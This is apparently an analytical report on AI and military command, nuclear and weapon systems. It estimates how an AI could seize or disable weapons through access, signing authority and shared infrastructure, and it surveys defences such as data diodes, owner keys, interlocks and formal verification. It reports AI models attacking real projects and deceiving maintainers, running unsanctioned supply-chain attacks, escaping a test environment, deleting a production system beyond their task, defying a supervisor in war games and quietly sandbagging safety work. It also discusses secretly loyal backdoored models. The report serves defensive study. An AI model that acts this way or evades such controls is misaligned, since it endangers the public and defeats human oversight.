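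In a policy statement in the defence act for fiscal 2025, Congress said that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the validation of messages from command authorities and the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision. The statement covers some communications software but does not mention warning sensors. Older laws on cyberattack address both more fully. One requires the Pentagon to assess the resilience of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) every year, and another ordered an independent review of the weapons, the command network and the warning system.

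On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly went further than any of these commitments by adopting *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. The non-binding resolution demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI, and urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies ruling out systems that "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. No nuclear-armed state voted for it. According to the United Nations, the United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea were among those that voted against it, and RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* notes that China, India and Pakistan abstained.

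US policy forbids letting machines launch missiles, so the US vote does not necessarily mean that Washington wants them to. American diplomats objected to a related resolution on military AI because they thought it could lead to "a global governance regime" for the technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The Assembly put nuclear command systems on the agenda for its next session, which opened in September 2026.

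None of these texts clearly covers ordinary military software whose results end up in a nuclear briefing. Shanahan gives the example of Maven's computer-vision models. An analyst might also use a language model to summarise intelligence about an enemy's missile units, and a general might repeat the summary to the president without knowing that AI had written any of it. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. This rule would be useful, but officials could disclose only the uses they knew about.

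In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), but he thought AI would almost certainly be used in neighbouring systems. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told Congress that the command would use AI to speed up human decisions while keeping a person "in the loop".

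### How far other forces could copy this

There is no public record of a remote intruder launching or arming an American nuclear weapon. A near miss could have been kept secret, but Borja found that none of the weaknesses described in the study would by itself let an attacker retarget and launch a missile. Isolation, secret codes and human checks have together made such an attack very difficult.

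Isolation works for nuclear missiles partly because a missile in a silo needs little from outside. It stores its possible targets in advance and can wait years for a short message. By contrast, an F-35 needs current data on enemy radars, and a pilot steering an interceptor drone needs live video. The F-35 and the drone would lose much of their military value if they were as isolated as a Minuteman.

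Few other forces could afford the isolation used in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). NC3 is estimated to cost about $15 billion a year, for a force with 400 land-based missiles plus submarines and bombers. That includes satellites and aircraft as well as security, so isolation accounts for only part of the cost. The total is still about 40 times what the Army's main contract for its new command network could cost in a year.

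An isolated system can still give a false warning. On 3 June 1980, a screen at a US command post falsely showed Soviet missiles on their way. Bomber crews received orders to start their engines, and other crews prepared missiles for launch. Staff realised something was wrong because the number of missiles kept changing, with no pattern that resembled an attack. An intruder trying to deceive them would presumably choose more believable numbers.

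Requiring two kinds of sensor makes such a deception harder, but software has to combine their data, and someone who corrupted that software could falsify both sets of data at once. Officers would then need a source that bypassed the software, such as a telephone line to the crew of a radar station, and enough time to use it.

The United States could give its presidents more time by ending the option to launch before enemy missiles arrive. It could also block launches physically. Technicians already use extra pins or a manual switch to prevent a launch during maintenance. Borja notes that the Air Force could leave these safeguards in place every day, and no hacker or faulty program could remove them. But a team would have to visit each silo before a launch, which would take minutes to hours, and enemy missiles might arrive first. Blair thought it safer to take the missiles off alert or scrap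 them. The Air Force denies that the missiles are on a hair trigger and values them because they can respond faster than its other nuclear weapons.

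## Whether an AI system could take control by these routes

Nobody has publicly reported an AI system seizing a weapon, nuclear or otherwise. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., June 2026) stated that there was no confirmed case of an AI system operating outside human control. Within weeks, AI models undergoing security tests had attacked real software projects and companies on the internet without being told to. Taking command of an army's drones would be much harder and would require an AI system to succeed at several separate steps.

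### Five steps and their odds

The AI would need access to a network or tool through which military software or orders pass. It would need to be able to issue changes there, either because somebody had given it that job or because it had stolen the means. The weapons would have to accept the changes. The effect would also have to serve the AI's aim, and disabling drones would do little for a system that needs them to fire. Finally, people would have to be unable to reverse the change in time.

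If each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, the chance of the whole is their product:

P(control) = P(access) × P(authority) × P(acceptance) × P(useful effect) × P(no reversal in time)

Nobody has measured these probabilities, so these numbers are only illustrative. Suppose an AI system that attempts a takeover has a 50 percent chance of gaining access, then a 30 percent chance of gaining authority, a 40 percent chance that the weapons accept its changes, a 20 percent chance that the effect serves its aim, and a 25 percent chance that people fail to reverse it in time. Multiplying these gives 0.3 percent, or about one attempt in 330.

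Small disagreements about each step become large ones about the conclusion. Five steps with a 50 percent chance each give an overall chance of 3 percent, while five steps at 90 percent give 59 percent. One good barrier can also greatly reduce the overall chance. If the weapons accepted the changes 4 percent of the time instead of 40, the original 0.3 percent would fall to 0.03. Repeated attempts help the attacker, since 100 attempts at 0.3 percent each would have a 26 percent chance of succeeding at least once, provided the defenders learned nothing from the failures.

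Success at the different steps may also have a common cause. A very capable AI would be better at all of them, and an AI that already wrote a vendor's software would have access, authority and valid signatures at once. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that AI is this capable, in which case each of five steps has a 90 percent chance of success, and that otherwise each step has a 10 percent chance. The average chance for each step is then 18 percent, and multiplying the five averages gives about 0.02 percent. The correct figure is about 6 percent, roughly 300 times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the case in which AI is strong at every step. An estimate that treats the steps as independent is therefore likely to be too low.

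### Access to military networks

Human testers used to find American weapons easy to break into. The essay on Schneier on Security quotes GAO's 2018 finding that Pentagon testers "routinely found mission-critical cyber vulnerabilities" in weapons under development. GAO also reported that the officials in charge believed the weapons were secure and dismissed some results as unrealistic. When GAO looked again in 2021, three of the five programs it reviewed had left security requirements out of their contracts.

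Those findings are now old, and recent public results are more limited. DOT&E's latest tests of the F-35 found further weaknesses but were far from complete. Flaws evidently remain, but the public cannot tell how easily an attacker could exploit them.

The evidence about what AI can do is better. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, builds simulated networks called cyber ranges and has AI models attack them. In April 2026, a model completed AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network for the first time. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a much harder range with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in.

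Zero Energy is a test network that imitates a company doing sensitive research. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it. The models started on one computer with a network connection but no login for the company's systems, and had to gain administrative control of the Windows machines in the research department. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and the slightly older GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took just over five hours.

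The conditions favoured the models. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists them:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse.
- Automated protection ran on the computers, but no person or AI was responding to the attack.
- One of Windows's own security features was off because it did not work well in the simulation.
- A mistake in a router's settings let the models reach protected servers without first breaking into the outer ones.
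- The network was small, with no real users, old equipment or cloud services.

A military network would, at least in principle, have people monitoring it, but it would also have old equipment and careless users, which usually help an attacker. AISI did not try to get the best possible performance from the models, and it notes that a human guide or a larger budget might have improved the results. The test shows that current models can break into a well-designed office network when nobody is defending it. It provides little evidence about networks with alert defenders and none about weapons, which run specialised software that the models were not tested on.

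The objection that present AI is too limited has therefore become weaker, but it still has some force. OpenAI rates a model's cyber ability as "Critical" if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, and AISI says its results support that rating for both Astra models. But *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models on real software and hardware, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved none of the challenges in the top "Elite" category. It solved 39 percent of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Unlike a contractor's office computers, a weapon with a small amount of well-tested code and no network connection probably belongs with the Elite challenges.

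An AI system may not have to break into military networks, since the Pentagon has put Claude on its own. An air gap does not keep out a model that technicians carry across it and install, even if it stops intruders.

### Authority to change software

Sending an update to a missile usually requires a signing key, an account on a management server or a job writing the software, so breaking into a contractor's office is not enough. Of these, an AI system could most easily get the job. If a vendor used AI to write and maintain its code, the AI's work would go through the normal build and receive a genuine signature, as the intruders' code did at SolarWinds. Some Pentagon contractors have already used Claude to create products.

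Two sets of tests show that AI models sometimes try to change software they have no permission to change. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a security challenge that the institute gave seven models in July 2026, running it 122 times with access to the open internet. In ten runs, a model took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, a model tried to get malicious code accepted into a real open-source project and tried to deceive its maintainers, but a human maintainer refused the code.

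AISI found no resulting harm. It had turned off some safeguards, and mistakes in the instructions sometimes made the task look impossible by legitimate means. It also could not tell when the models understood that their actions were real. But some models behaved this way even with correct instructions, and AISI says that in several cases only human vigilance stopped them.

The institute then tested GPT-6 Astra in fully simulated scenarios before the model's release. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that it attempted these attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or the earlier GPT-5.5. Constantin's *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (2026) gives the rate as 29.2 percent of simulations. The scenarios resemble tests in which models had misbehaved before, so the figure does not estimate how often an AI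 programmer at a defence company would sabotage its employer.

A defence company also has barriers that an open-source project lacks. Its programmers have named accounts, a second person should review each change, and the customer may scan the finished code. The Army now requires such scans for its new command network, though they can miss a flaw that a skilled programmer has hidden. If AI writes more code than people can read, reviewers will probably rely on other AI systems to check it. This helps if the reviewing system is independent of the one that wrote the code, but two copies of the same model may share a fault or aim, in which case multiplying separate probabilities would be misleading.

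Bollinger and colleagues call one version of this "institutional compromise", in which an institution installs an AI agent for good reasons and the agent pursues its task beyond the limits people intended. They consider this a nearer danger than an AI that escapes onto the internet, because today's AI already has the abilities it requires. Their example is a coding agent at Amazon Web Services in December 2025. Staff gave it a routine bug to fix, and it decided that the most efficient solution was to delete the working system and rebuild it. The service was down for 13 hours. The agent had valid access and no hostile aim, and it did not need to deceive anyone.

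### Whether the weapons would accept the change

Armed forces use many different kinds of software. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists 26 AI-enabled military systems from nine countries, including Russian and Turkish attack drones, an Estonian ground vehicle and a Chinese patrol ship. More than 20 organisations developed them. A software change written for one system would normally have no effect on another, and each may have its own keys and loading equipment.

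This variety is a real obstacle to taking over many weapons at once. AI reduces part of the work, since a model that can write one malicious change can write 26. But it would still need a copy of each system's software to study and a way to deliver each change. Stuxnet's makers, for example, had to tailor their attack to a single plant.

Militaries are giving up some of this protection for speed by adopting shared management tools, combat systems and data layers. Ukraine's drones come from many workshops but share a satellite service, so a single speed limit affected many of them. An AI system trying to influence many weapons would do better to attack what they share than to attack each one separately.

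Neither signature checks nor mechanics who load files by hand block an AI that works for the vendor, but the mechanics do slow it down. If they have to visit every helicopter, a harmful version will take days or weeks to reach the whole fleet, and a fault in the first few aircraft may reveal the problem before the rest are updated. An attacker could avoid this early detection by making the change lie dormant, but would then have to decide in advance when it should take effect.

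### Disabling weapons and commanding them

Most of the routes in the earlier cases only disable weapons or make them less useful. SpaceX could ground fast drones by refusing service, the KA-SAT intruders could wipe modems, and someone who falsified the F-35's maintenance records could ground jets for a time. An F-35 with false mission data may fly into danger, but its pilot still decides where to go and what to attack. A company that trained a model to do some tasks badly would hamper its military users but could not direct them.

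Three routes could give an AI some command over the use of force. The most direct is the control link of an armed drone, because whoever sends the drone valid commands can steer it into a target. This is much harder than cutting the link, because the AI would have to control the operator's equipment or be able to imitate it. The AI would keep control only until the flight ended or the real operators noticed and jammed the link or shot the drone down.

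A false command picture could have a wider effect. An AI that altered the map in Maven or the Army's new network could cause officers to order strikes on targets it had chosen. It would not need to defeat any lock or signature on the weapon, but people would have to keep trusting the map, and they would soon stop after a series of strikes on the wrong targets. This route seems most dangerous when the attacker needs only one or two strikes, or when the war is moving too fast for anyone to check.

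Weapons that choose their own targets offer another route, because changing the trained model inside them changes what they attack. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that some attack drones can switch between waiting for a person's approval and acting alone. An attacker would have to change the model before launch and could not adjust it afterwards in response to events, so the attack would resemble planned sabotage more than command of an army. This limit would not apply to a drone that also received new instructions in flight.

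Nuclear weapons are the hardest for an AI to command. It would need the president's secret authorisation code and crews who accepted the order. It might have a better chance of influencing a nuclear decision through false warnings.

Soldiers and mechanics would limit what an AI could do even if it gained command. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, point out that a rogue weapon still needs fuel, ammunition and maintenance, so it can do only limited damage before its supplies run out. They compare the loss of one such machine to an industrial accident. A fighter needs crews to load its missiles, and they would be very unlikely to rearm an aircraft that had just attacked its own base. Crews can also refuse an order that looks wrong, but they have no reason to refuse one that looks normal.

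Armies depend on human crews and the people who supply them, which is the best reason to doubt that an AI could seize an army and keep it. Those crews and suppliers would have to keep working for the AI for months, either because they believed its orders came from their own commanders or because some people had knowingly joined it. Armies would depend less on people if machines took over loading, refuelling and repair, but no force has automated all three.

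An AI system trying to avoid shutdown, or a small group seizing a capital, might not need to keep an army. Disabling weapons would serve its aim if that left the armed forces unable to respond for a few days. In the illustrative figures, the chance of gaining access, authority and acceptance together was 6 percent. If stopping the weapons would serve the AI's aim in 80 percent of those cases, and people would fail to repair them in time in half of the remaining cases, the overall chance is 2.4 percent, eight times the figure for command.

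Dubber and Lazar argue that states have a motive to build AI agents that plan and carry out cyberattacks on their own, mainly against electricity, fuel and water supplies. A small state might want one as a "cyber dead hand" that would retaliate even if an enemy had killed its leaders or cut it off. Physical limits would not constrain such an agent, because it could copy itself between computers and would need no ammunition. An agent that escaped its makers' control would already be designed to do harm.

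When they wrote in 2025, there was no public evidence that anyone had deployed such an agent, and they thought its weakest point was deciding by itself what to do inside a real network. Agents have since improved at this. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) reports that in July 2026 an AI model under test found new vulnerabilities, escaped its test environment and broke into the working network of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Booz Allen is a defence consultancy that wants the United States to spend more in this field, but AISI's results also suggest that agents have improved.

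Copying itself would be harder for a large AI model than for a worm. Agent.btz could fit on a flash drive, while the most capable models need powerful servers. Bollinger and colleagues point out that a small number of cloud providers run most of this computing, so those companies are well placed to notice an escaped system and could presumably cut it off. They would be less likely to notice one running on private equipment. An agent of this kind would gain the power to cause blackouts, but it would not gain command of weapons unless it also got into one of the channels that control them.

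### Whether people could reverse it

Viasat took weeks to recover from the earlier attacks, and the Pentagon took more than a year. An AI system that only had to disable an enemy's forces during a short war could succeed even if every machine was working again a month later.

People who know they have lost command of a device can take it back more easily than they could repair a wiped one. Troops can switch off a radio, refuse to refuel a vehicle or destroy a drone. The attacker therefore has to stay hidden or act quickly. The more openly an AI used captured weapons, the sooner people would try to stop it.

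Even without an attack, people could also lose the ability to reverse a change. Dubber and Lazar summarise "gradual disempowerment", an idea Kulveit and colleagues proposed in 2025. As AI systems do more jobs better than people, institutions need people less, and human influence gradually declines even if no system is hostile. Bollinger and colleagues found a smaller version of this in their interviews with 14 specialists. Once an AI agent proves useful, its operators check its work less carefully, lose track of what it has done and hand over decisions they never meant to give up.

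Maven shows how this could happen in an armed force, because the small teams that use it could not do the same work by hand. They keep the authority to reject the software's proposals, but each rejection means striking fewer targets than planned. Commanders who no longer have the large staffs of earlier wars cannot easily go back to doing this work by hand.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Rivera and colleagues had five language models play the leaders of rival countries. All five tended to escalate conflicts, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. In a 2025 experiment with 12 newer models, Xu and colleagues found that some launched simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. Both experiments were simulations, and models have changed since.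 The results give no reason to think that any model sought power, but they do support continued oversight.

Gradual disempowerment fits the chain poorly because it can happen without a sudden seizure of control and may not serve any single AI's aim. It is probably the most likely way for people to lose some control over military decisions, since armed forces only have to keep doing what already works. It is also the slowest, which leaves time to notice it and to keep people trained in the older methods.

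### Where the motive would come from

All these estimates assume an AI system that tries to take control. With a compromised AI, a person supplies the motive and may also supply passwords, knowledge of the weapons and human accomplices, which makes several steps easier at once. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes the most serious version, which it calls secret loyalties. The head of an AI company, or someone else with enough access, trains a model to serve them while appearing to serve everyone. The model helps to build later models and passes the loyalty on. Armed forces eventually adopt one of these models, and the person it secretly serves can use it to seize power.

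In that scenario, the armed forces give the AI access and authority themselves, and their weapons accept its changes because they are designed to. A human leader can also do things an AI alone would find difficult, such as giving orders that look lawful or promising soldiers a reward. The difficult part is keeping the loyalty hidden. Many employees see how a large company trains its models, the customer tests them, and a loyalty that never appears in tests may not work as planned. The dispute over Claude showed that the Pentagon cannot detect a hidden loyalty by reading a model's weights, but it produced no evidence that anyone had tried to create one.

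Safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests help against ordinary outsiders. OpenAI says that in its tests of attempts to trick the models, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These safeguards would do nothing against an insider who controlled the training, and they are not designed to stop a model that acts without being asked.

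A misaligned AI would need its own motive to take control, and the evidence for such a motive is weaker. The models in AISI's July tests attacked outsiders to finish their assigned task, and AISI does not suggest that they were seeking power. A model could conceivably also seize military systems as a means to some other end, but that would be a much bigger step than breaking a rule to solve a puzzle.

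METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's own risk assessment in October 2026. Its best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models had been low in July, mainly because the models were not capable enough. It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk. If METR is right that limited capability kept the risk low, that protection will weaken as the models improve.

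In November OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra had done worse work on some AI safety research without saying so. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* that the company's monitors mostly missed it. This does not show that the model wanted control of anything. But an armed force that depends on AI to write and check its software needs to detect when the AI is deliberately doing the job badly, which OpenAI could not reliably do with its own model.

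A compromised AI is therefore a more immediate danger than a misaligned one. States already attack each other's military networks, and AI is making those attacks cheaper, so a state could soon use AI to disable an enemy's drones or communications for days or weeks. To take lasting command of an army, a misaligned AI would need a motive that nobody has yet observed in an AI system, and thousands of people would have to keep loading its weapons.

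## Isolating weapons from outside software, and what it costs

One good barrier between a weapon and outside software can greatly reduce the chance that an AI takes control of the weapon, and engineers have several to choose from. Each blocks some of the routes described in the earlier cases, but most also delay the updates that keep a weapon useful.

### One-way links

A one-way transfer device, or data diode, usually has a light source on one side and a light sensor on the other. No software can make it carry a signal backwards, because it has no parts for doing so. What it protects depends on its direction. An outward diode lets a ship send maintenance records ashore without giving an intruder on the shore network a way in. An inward diode lets a headquarters receive new maps but prevents spyware on its network from sending anything out.

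Equipment sometimes sends data that its owner does not expect. Ticong (2026) reports in *Royal Navy Cuts Camera Internet Access After Drones Contact Chinese IP* that a British defence ministry assessment found that cameras from an outside supplier, fitted to naval drone boats, were contacting an internet address in China. Officials then cut off the cameras' internet access. The contact does not prove spying, but spying would have been a less urgent concern if outgoing traffic had already been blocked.

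A remotely piloted drone cannot use a diode for its control link, because commands go one way and video comes back the other. A diode also lets through harmful files travelling in the permitted direction, so the receiving computer has to check what arrives. The program that reads an incoming file is called a parser. DARPA's *HACMS*, a case study from the Pentagon's advanced research agency, links faulty parsers to a significant share of successful attacks. A strict parser, which accepts only one simple format, would stop a file crafted to crash the computer, but it would pass a well-formed mission data file that labelled a hostile radar as harmless.

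### Keys and builds under the owner's control

The armed force could hold its own signing key and set the weapon to accept only updates signed by both the force and the supplier. The supplier could then no longer change the weapon's software without permission, and an intruder who stole the supplier's key would still need the force's key, kept in a military safe. This protection disappears if the officer who holds the force's key signs updates without checking them. The force also has to keep a spare key elsewhere, or a fire in one office could leave it unable to update its own weapons.

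Some proposals for governing AI would instead make hardware depend on outside updates. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes AI chips in tamper-proof cases that could stop working unless they installed new firmware regularly, for example every three months. The aim is to let rival states verify each other's promises about AI. The paper mentions military drones as a speculative use, but says it would be very hard to stop an army from replacing the chip during a war. An army would have good reason to replace it, since whoever issued the updates could disable the drone by withholding them.

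Before signing an update, the armed force could inspect the source code, build the file itself and compare it with the supplier's. This comparison would probably have exposed the tampering at SolarWinds. It would not reveal a flaw in the source code that the inspectors had missed, and if both sides used the same compromised build tool, their files would match despite the tampering.

It is impractical to check a large AI model by rebuilding it, because that would mean repeating the training at enormous cost, and the new weights would probably not match the old ones. A military can still compute a digital fingerprint of the weights to confirm that a deployed model is the one its testers examined.

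A force needs legal rights to the source code and the keys, and it has the most bargaining power to get them before it buys. General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in 2026 that "we have to write better contracts". He argued that existing arrangements suit fixed hardware better than software that needs continuous security updates, according to The Record's *Pentagon grapples with securing AI as it moves toward autonomous warfare*.

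### Pinning and rollback

Version pinning blocks a harmful new version for as long as the owner delays updating, but the pinned version may already contain a dormant change. The pin has to cover data files and settings as well as code, as CrowdStrike's customers discovered. Pinning has no effect on software that runs on someone else's servers, so Ukraine could not have used it to prevent changes to the speed limits on its satellite links. The Pentagon's 30-day rule for new AI models also conflicts with pinning.

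An owner's key would also let mechanics return to an earlier software version without letting an attacker reinstall a flawed one. The device could refuse old versions unless the armed force signed a permission naming that device and that version. An attacker would need the military key to forge that permission. Reinstalling an earlier version helps only if the fault is in the software being replaced, which was not the case for the engineers whose simulations Fast16 falsified.

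### Switches that software cannot move

A physical interlock is a pin, plug or switch that breaks the circuit that fires a missile or releases a bomb. Chinook mechanics use the same principle when they pull circuit breakers before loading new software. An interlock protects against an intruder, a careless programmer or a misaligned AI, and its designers do not have to predict which flaw an attacker will find.

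The switch has to physically interrupt the circuit. If it only sends a request to a computer, the computer may not act on it. Even a physical interlock protects people only until somebody arms the weapon. The pilot of a crewed aircraft can wait until just before an attack to do this, but ground crews have to arm most drones before take-off. Software can also steer an exploding drone into a target without releasing anything. The switch also offers no protection when a false map leads an officer to close it.

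### Different software in parallel fleets

An armed force could buy two kinds of drone with different autopilots, so that a bad update to one autopilot would still leave half the fleet flying. It would have to pay for two sets of software, tests and training, which few countries could afford for an expensive aircraft. The cost is more reasonable for cheap drones, and Ukraine's many workshops already provide some of this variety.

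The two halves may have more in common than their buyer realises, such as a satellite service or map data. They could also have the same flaws, because programmers who work separately often make mistakes in the same difficult places, and the two companies might use the same AI model to write code.

### The HACMS helicopter

Many of these measures rely on a weapon's own software to enforce the rules. DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme tested how far mathematics could guarantee that the software would do so. According to *DARPA touts 'formal methods' for nipping cyber disasters in the bud* (Albon, 2025), the programme ran from 2012 to 2016, and a demonstration followed in 2017 on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot.

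DARPA says Boeing's engineers were confident that the original helicopter was immune to cyberattack. A Red Team of professional hackers broke into it within an hour, then went on to reach the computer that controlled its flight. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) attributes the initial break-in to configuration and memory faults involving other companies' components.

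Engineers then rebuilt much of the software using formal verification. This means writing a precise specification of what a program must do and proving mathematically that the program meets it for every possible input, whereas ordinary tests try only some inputs. The central component was seL4, a small operating system core that divides a computer into compartments and lets them exchange only messages the designers have allowed.

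The helicopter had two computers. One communicated with the ground and ran the camera, and the other flew the aircraft. The engineers put seL4 on the first and left a commercial, unverified operating system on the second, which outsiders could reach only through the first. They also rewrote critical programs in a language that prevents common memory errors. They did not try to verify the whole helicopter, which would have been infeasible at the rate of the seL4 proof. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) puts that proof at about 20 person-years for roughly 10,000 lines of code, so the 87,000 lines originally on the first computer would have taken about 170 person-years.

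The Red Team received the design documents, the source code, the finished programs and the results of the engineers' own analysis. It had six weeks and did not get in. DARPA then gave it access to the compartment that held the camera software, as if the camera's supplier had been compromised, and it could not get out. It failed again with the helicopter in flight and two test pilots on board. The pilots noticed no difference in how the aircraft flew.

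The flight tests included two attacks much like those in earlier cases. In one, a compromised maintenance device plugged into a USB socket injected a virus. In the other, hostile code in the camera software tried to reroute the helicopter into forbidden airspace. Both attacks failed against the new software.

This is strong evidence, because the attackers knew more about the helicopter than most real enemies would and had easily beaten the earlier version. But it comes from a small number of attacks on a research prototype. Cofer and colleagues also assumed that any command from an authorised user was legitimate, even one that would crash the aircraft. They write that "no straightforward mitigation is possible" if an attacker takes over such a user's identity. They also could not prevent jamming and could only specify what the aircraft should do without a link.

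HACMS would have confined a compromised AI program to its own compartment, which is useful for an armed force that wants to use an AI program without fully trusting it. It would not have stopped a supplier with the right to replace seL4 itself, or an AI that had taken over the real ground station.

### How far verification had spread by 2026

In February 2025 Albon reported that Pentagon programmes had made only limited use of DARPA's tools. Kathleen Fisher, who directed the DARPA office responsible, said officials had developed a "learned helplessness" about software flaws. DARPA lists drawbacks of formal methods, including the expertise they require, a steep learning curve and unpolished tools.

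DARPA now pays for part of the work on systems already in service. Its *Resilient Software Systems Capstone* describes projects of about 24 months that will measure the cost, time and skill required. One project covers the MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Air Force Reaper Drones to Test New Anti-Hacking Software* reported in June 2025 that the Air Force would overhaul the Reaper's code over two years, starting by running the tools on past versions. Verification might speed up updates, since conventional checks often lead to test cycles of 12 to 18 months, according to Defence Industry Europe's *DARPA and U.S. Air Force launch cyber resilience upgrade for MQ-9 Reaper*.

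Some products and many prototypes use seL4. The programme of the seL4 Summit (2026) includes products from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, satellite software developed with a US Air Force laboratory, and an early version for the Army's ground robots. Collins Aerospace (2025) ran unmodified software for a group of surveillance drones inside a compartment on seL4, but only in simulation. One Summit panel addressed a certification deadlock in which regulators will not require verification until the tools are mature, and companies will not invest in the tools until regulators create a market.

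AI has begun to make formal verification more affordable. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 points where data enters those libraries and show that, within a mathematical model of one kind of computer, no input below 64 megabytes will crash the program. An attempt to prove the same about CrowdStrike's Falcon would probably have exposed the fault behind the 2024 crashes, because the proof would have had to cover a data file that referred to a missing item.

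The next month, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) described how Google DeepMind's AI agents proved key security properties of the software behind the Signal messaging app. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. They worked on the machine code that a processor runs and did not need a modified version of the software.

An armed force would not have to trust the AI that wrote such a proof, because a small, separate program checks every step and rejects an invalid proof, as the computer scientist Kleppmann (2025) explained in *Prediction*. A vendor could use an AI to write a weapon's code and require it to supply a proof with each update. This is a better safeguard than having a second AI read the code, because the two AIs might share a fault or an aim.

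But people still have to read the specification. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, point out that a checked proof covers only its specification and its model of the computer. The Signal proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and models, which people or other tools have to get right. A compromised AI that could not fake a proof might instead leave one condition out of the specification, and every later check would pass.

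### Why a proof does not cover an AI's judgement

One rule in seL4's specification is that no compartment may change another's data without permission. Nobody can write a comparable rule for a neural network that finds enemy tanks in video, because no known formula separates every image of a tank from every image of a bus, so engineers train the network on examples instead.

Formal proofs can establish narrower properties of the system around a neural network, such as that the program running the network will not crash, or that the network's output can reach a weapon only through a gate that enforces fixed limits. Such a gate could reject a route outside an assigned area but could not detect that a target inside the area was a school. For a language model that summarises intelligence, a proof could establish that the summary reached the right officer unaltered, but not that it was true.

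A system without a neural network can also fail even if each of its components is correct. In a keynote for the seL4 Summit, Anjana Rajan of the company Atalanta warned that each component may behave exactly as proven while the complete system remains unpredictable. For example, two proven programs can produce a wrong result together if one sends a distance in feet and the other reads it as metres.

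### The "decision sovereignty" proposal

In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) focus on the system around a commercial AI model, since nobody can prove that the model itself will judge well. Prompted by the dispute over Claude, they propose that a state should keep "decision sovereignty", meaning control over which of a model's outputs may inform which actions, which model handles each task, which version runs, what limits apply, what the system records and who approves the final action.

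They identify five routes by which a supplier can influence military decisions without formal authority or bad intent. The supplier can build its own rules into the model or the terms of service, which they call policy injection. It can change the model's behaviour through updates, which they call version drift. It can suspend, narrow or reprice access, and the possibility alone gives it leverage. It may know things about the model that the user cannot check, so officers may be unable to work out why the model refused a request. Finally, staff may gradually adapt their expectations to what the dominant model does well and what it will not do.

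No contract or technical lock prevents the last of these. Something similar could happen to headquarters that use Maven until nobody remembers the older methods.

Wei and Shu would place the supplier's model inside software that the state owns:

- Incoming data carries a label with its source and reliability.
- One or more models analyse the data and return answers in a common format, so the rest of the system does not depend on one company's product.
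- State-run software chooses the model, applies the state's own rules and switches to another model or a simpler method if necessary.
- A designated person approves any action with serious consequences, and no model can trigger one by itself.
- The system records the model version, the prompts and every human intervention, which helps staff investigate an error and return to an earlier version.

They also suggest that buyers ask whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification.

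This is a design proposal, and nobody has tested it in the field. Wei and Shu call their argument conceptual, and they withhold their design's internal methods as trade secrets, which would make an independent test harder. Most of the safeguards are still sensible because they apply known practices, such as pinning and human approval, to AI models.

The proposal has two weak points. Somebody has to write and maintain the state-run software, and in the United States Palantir's Maven already does part of that job, so the dependence might only move from one company to another. Putting its own rules around a model also cannot give the state the full control over refusals that Wei and Shu want. If a model's training leads it to refuse a lawful task, the surrounding software can only try another model.

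### Updating a fleet in stages

An armed force that accepts outside updates can limit the damage from a bad one by installing each update on a few machines first. For example, an army with 1,000 vehicles could update 10 on day 0, another 100 on day 7 and the remaining 890 on day 14, stopping as soon as something goes wrong.

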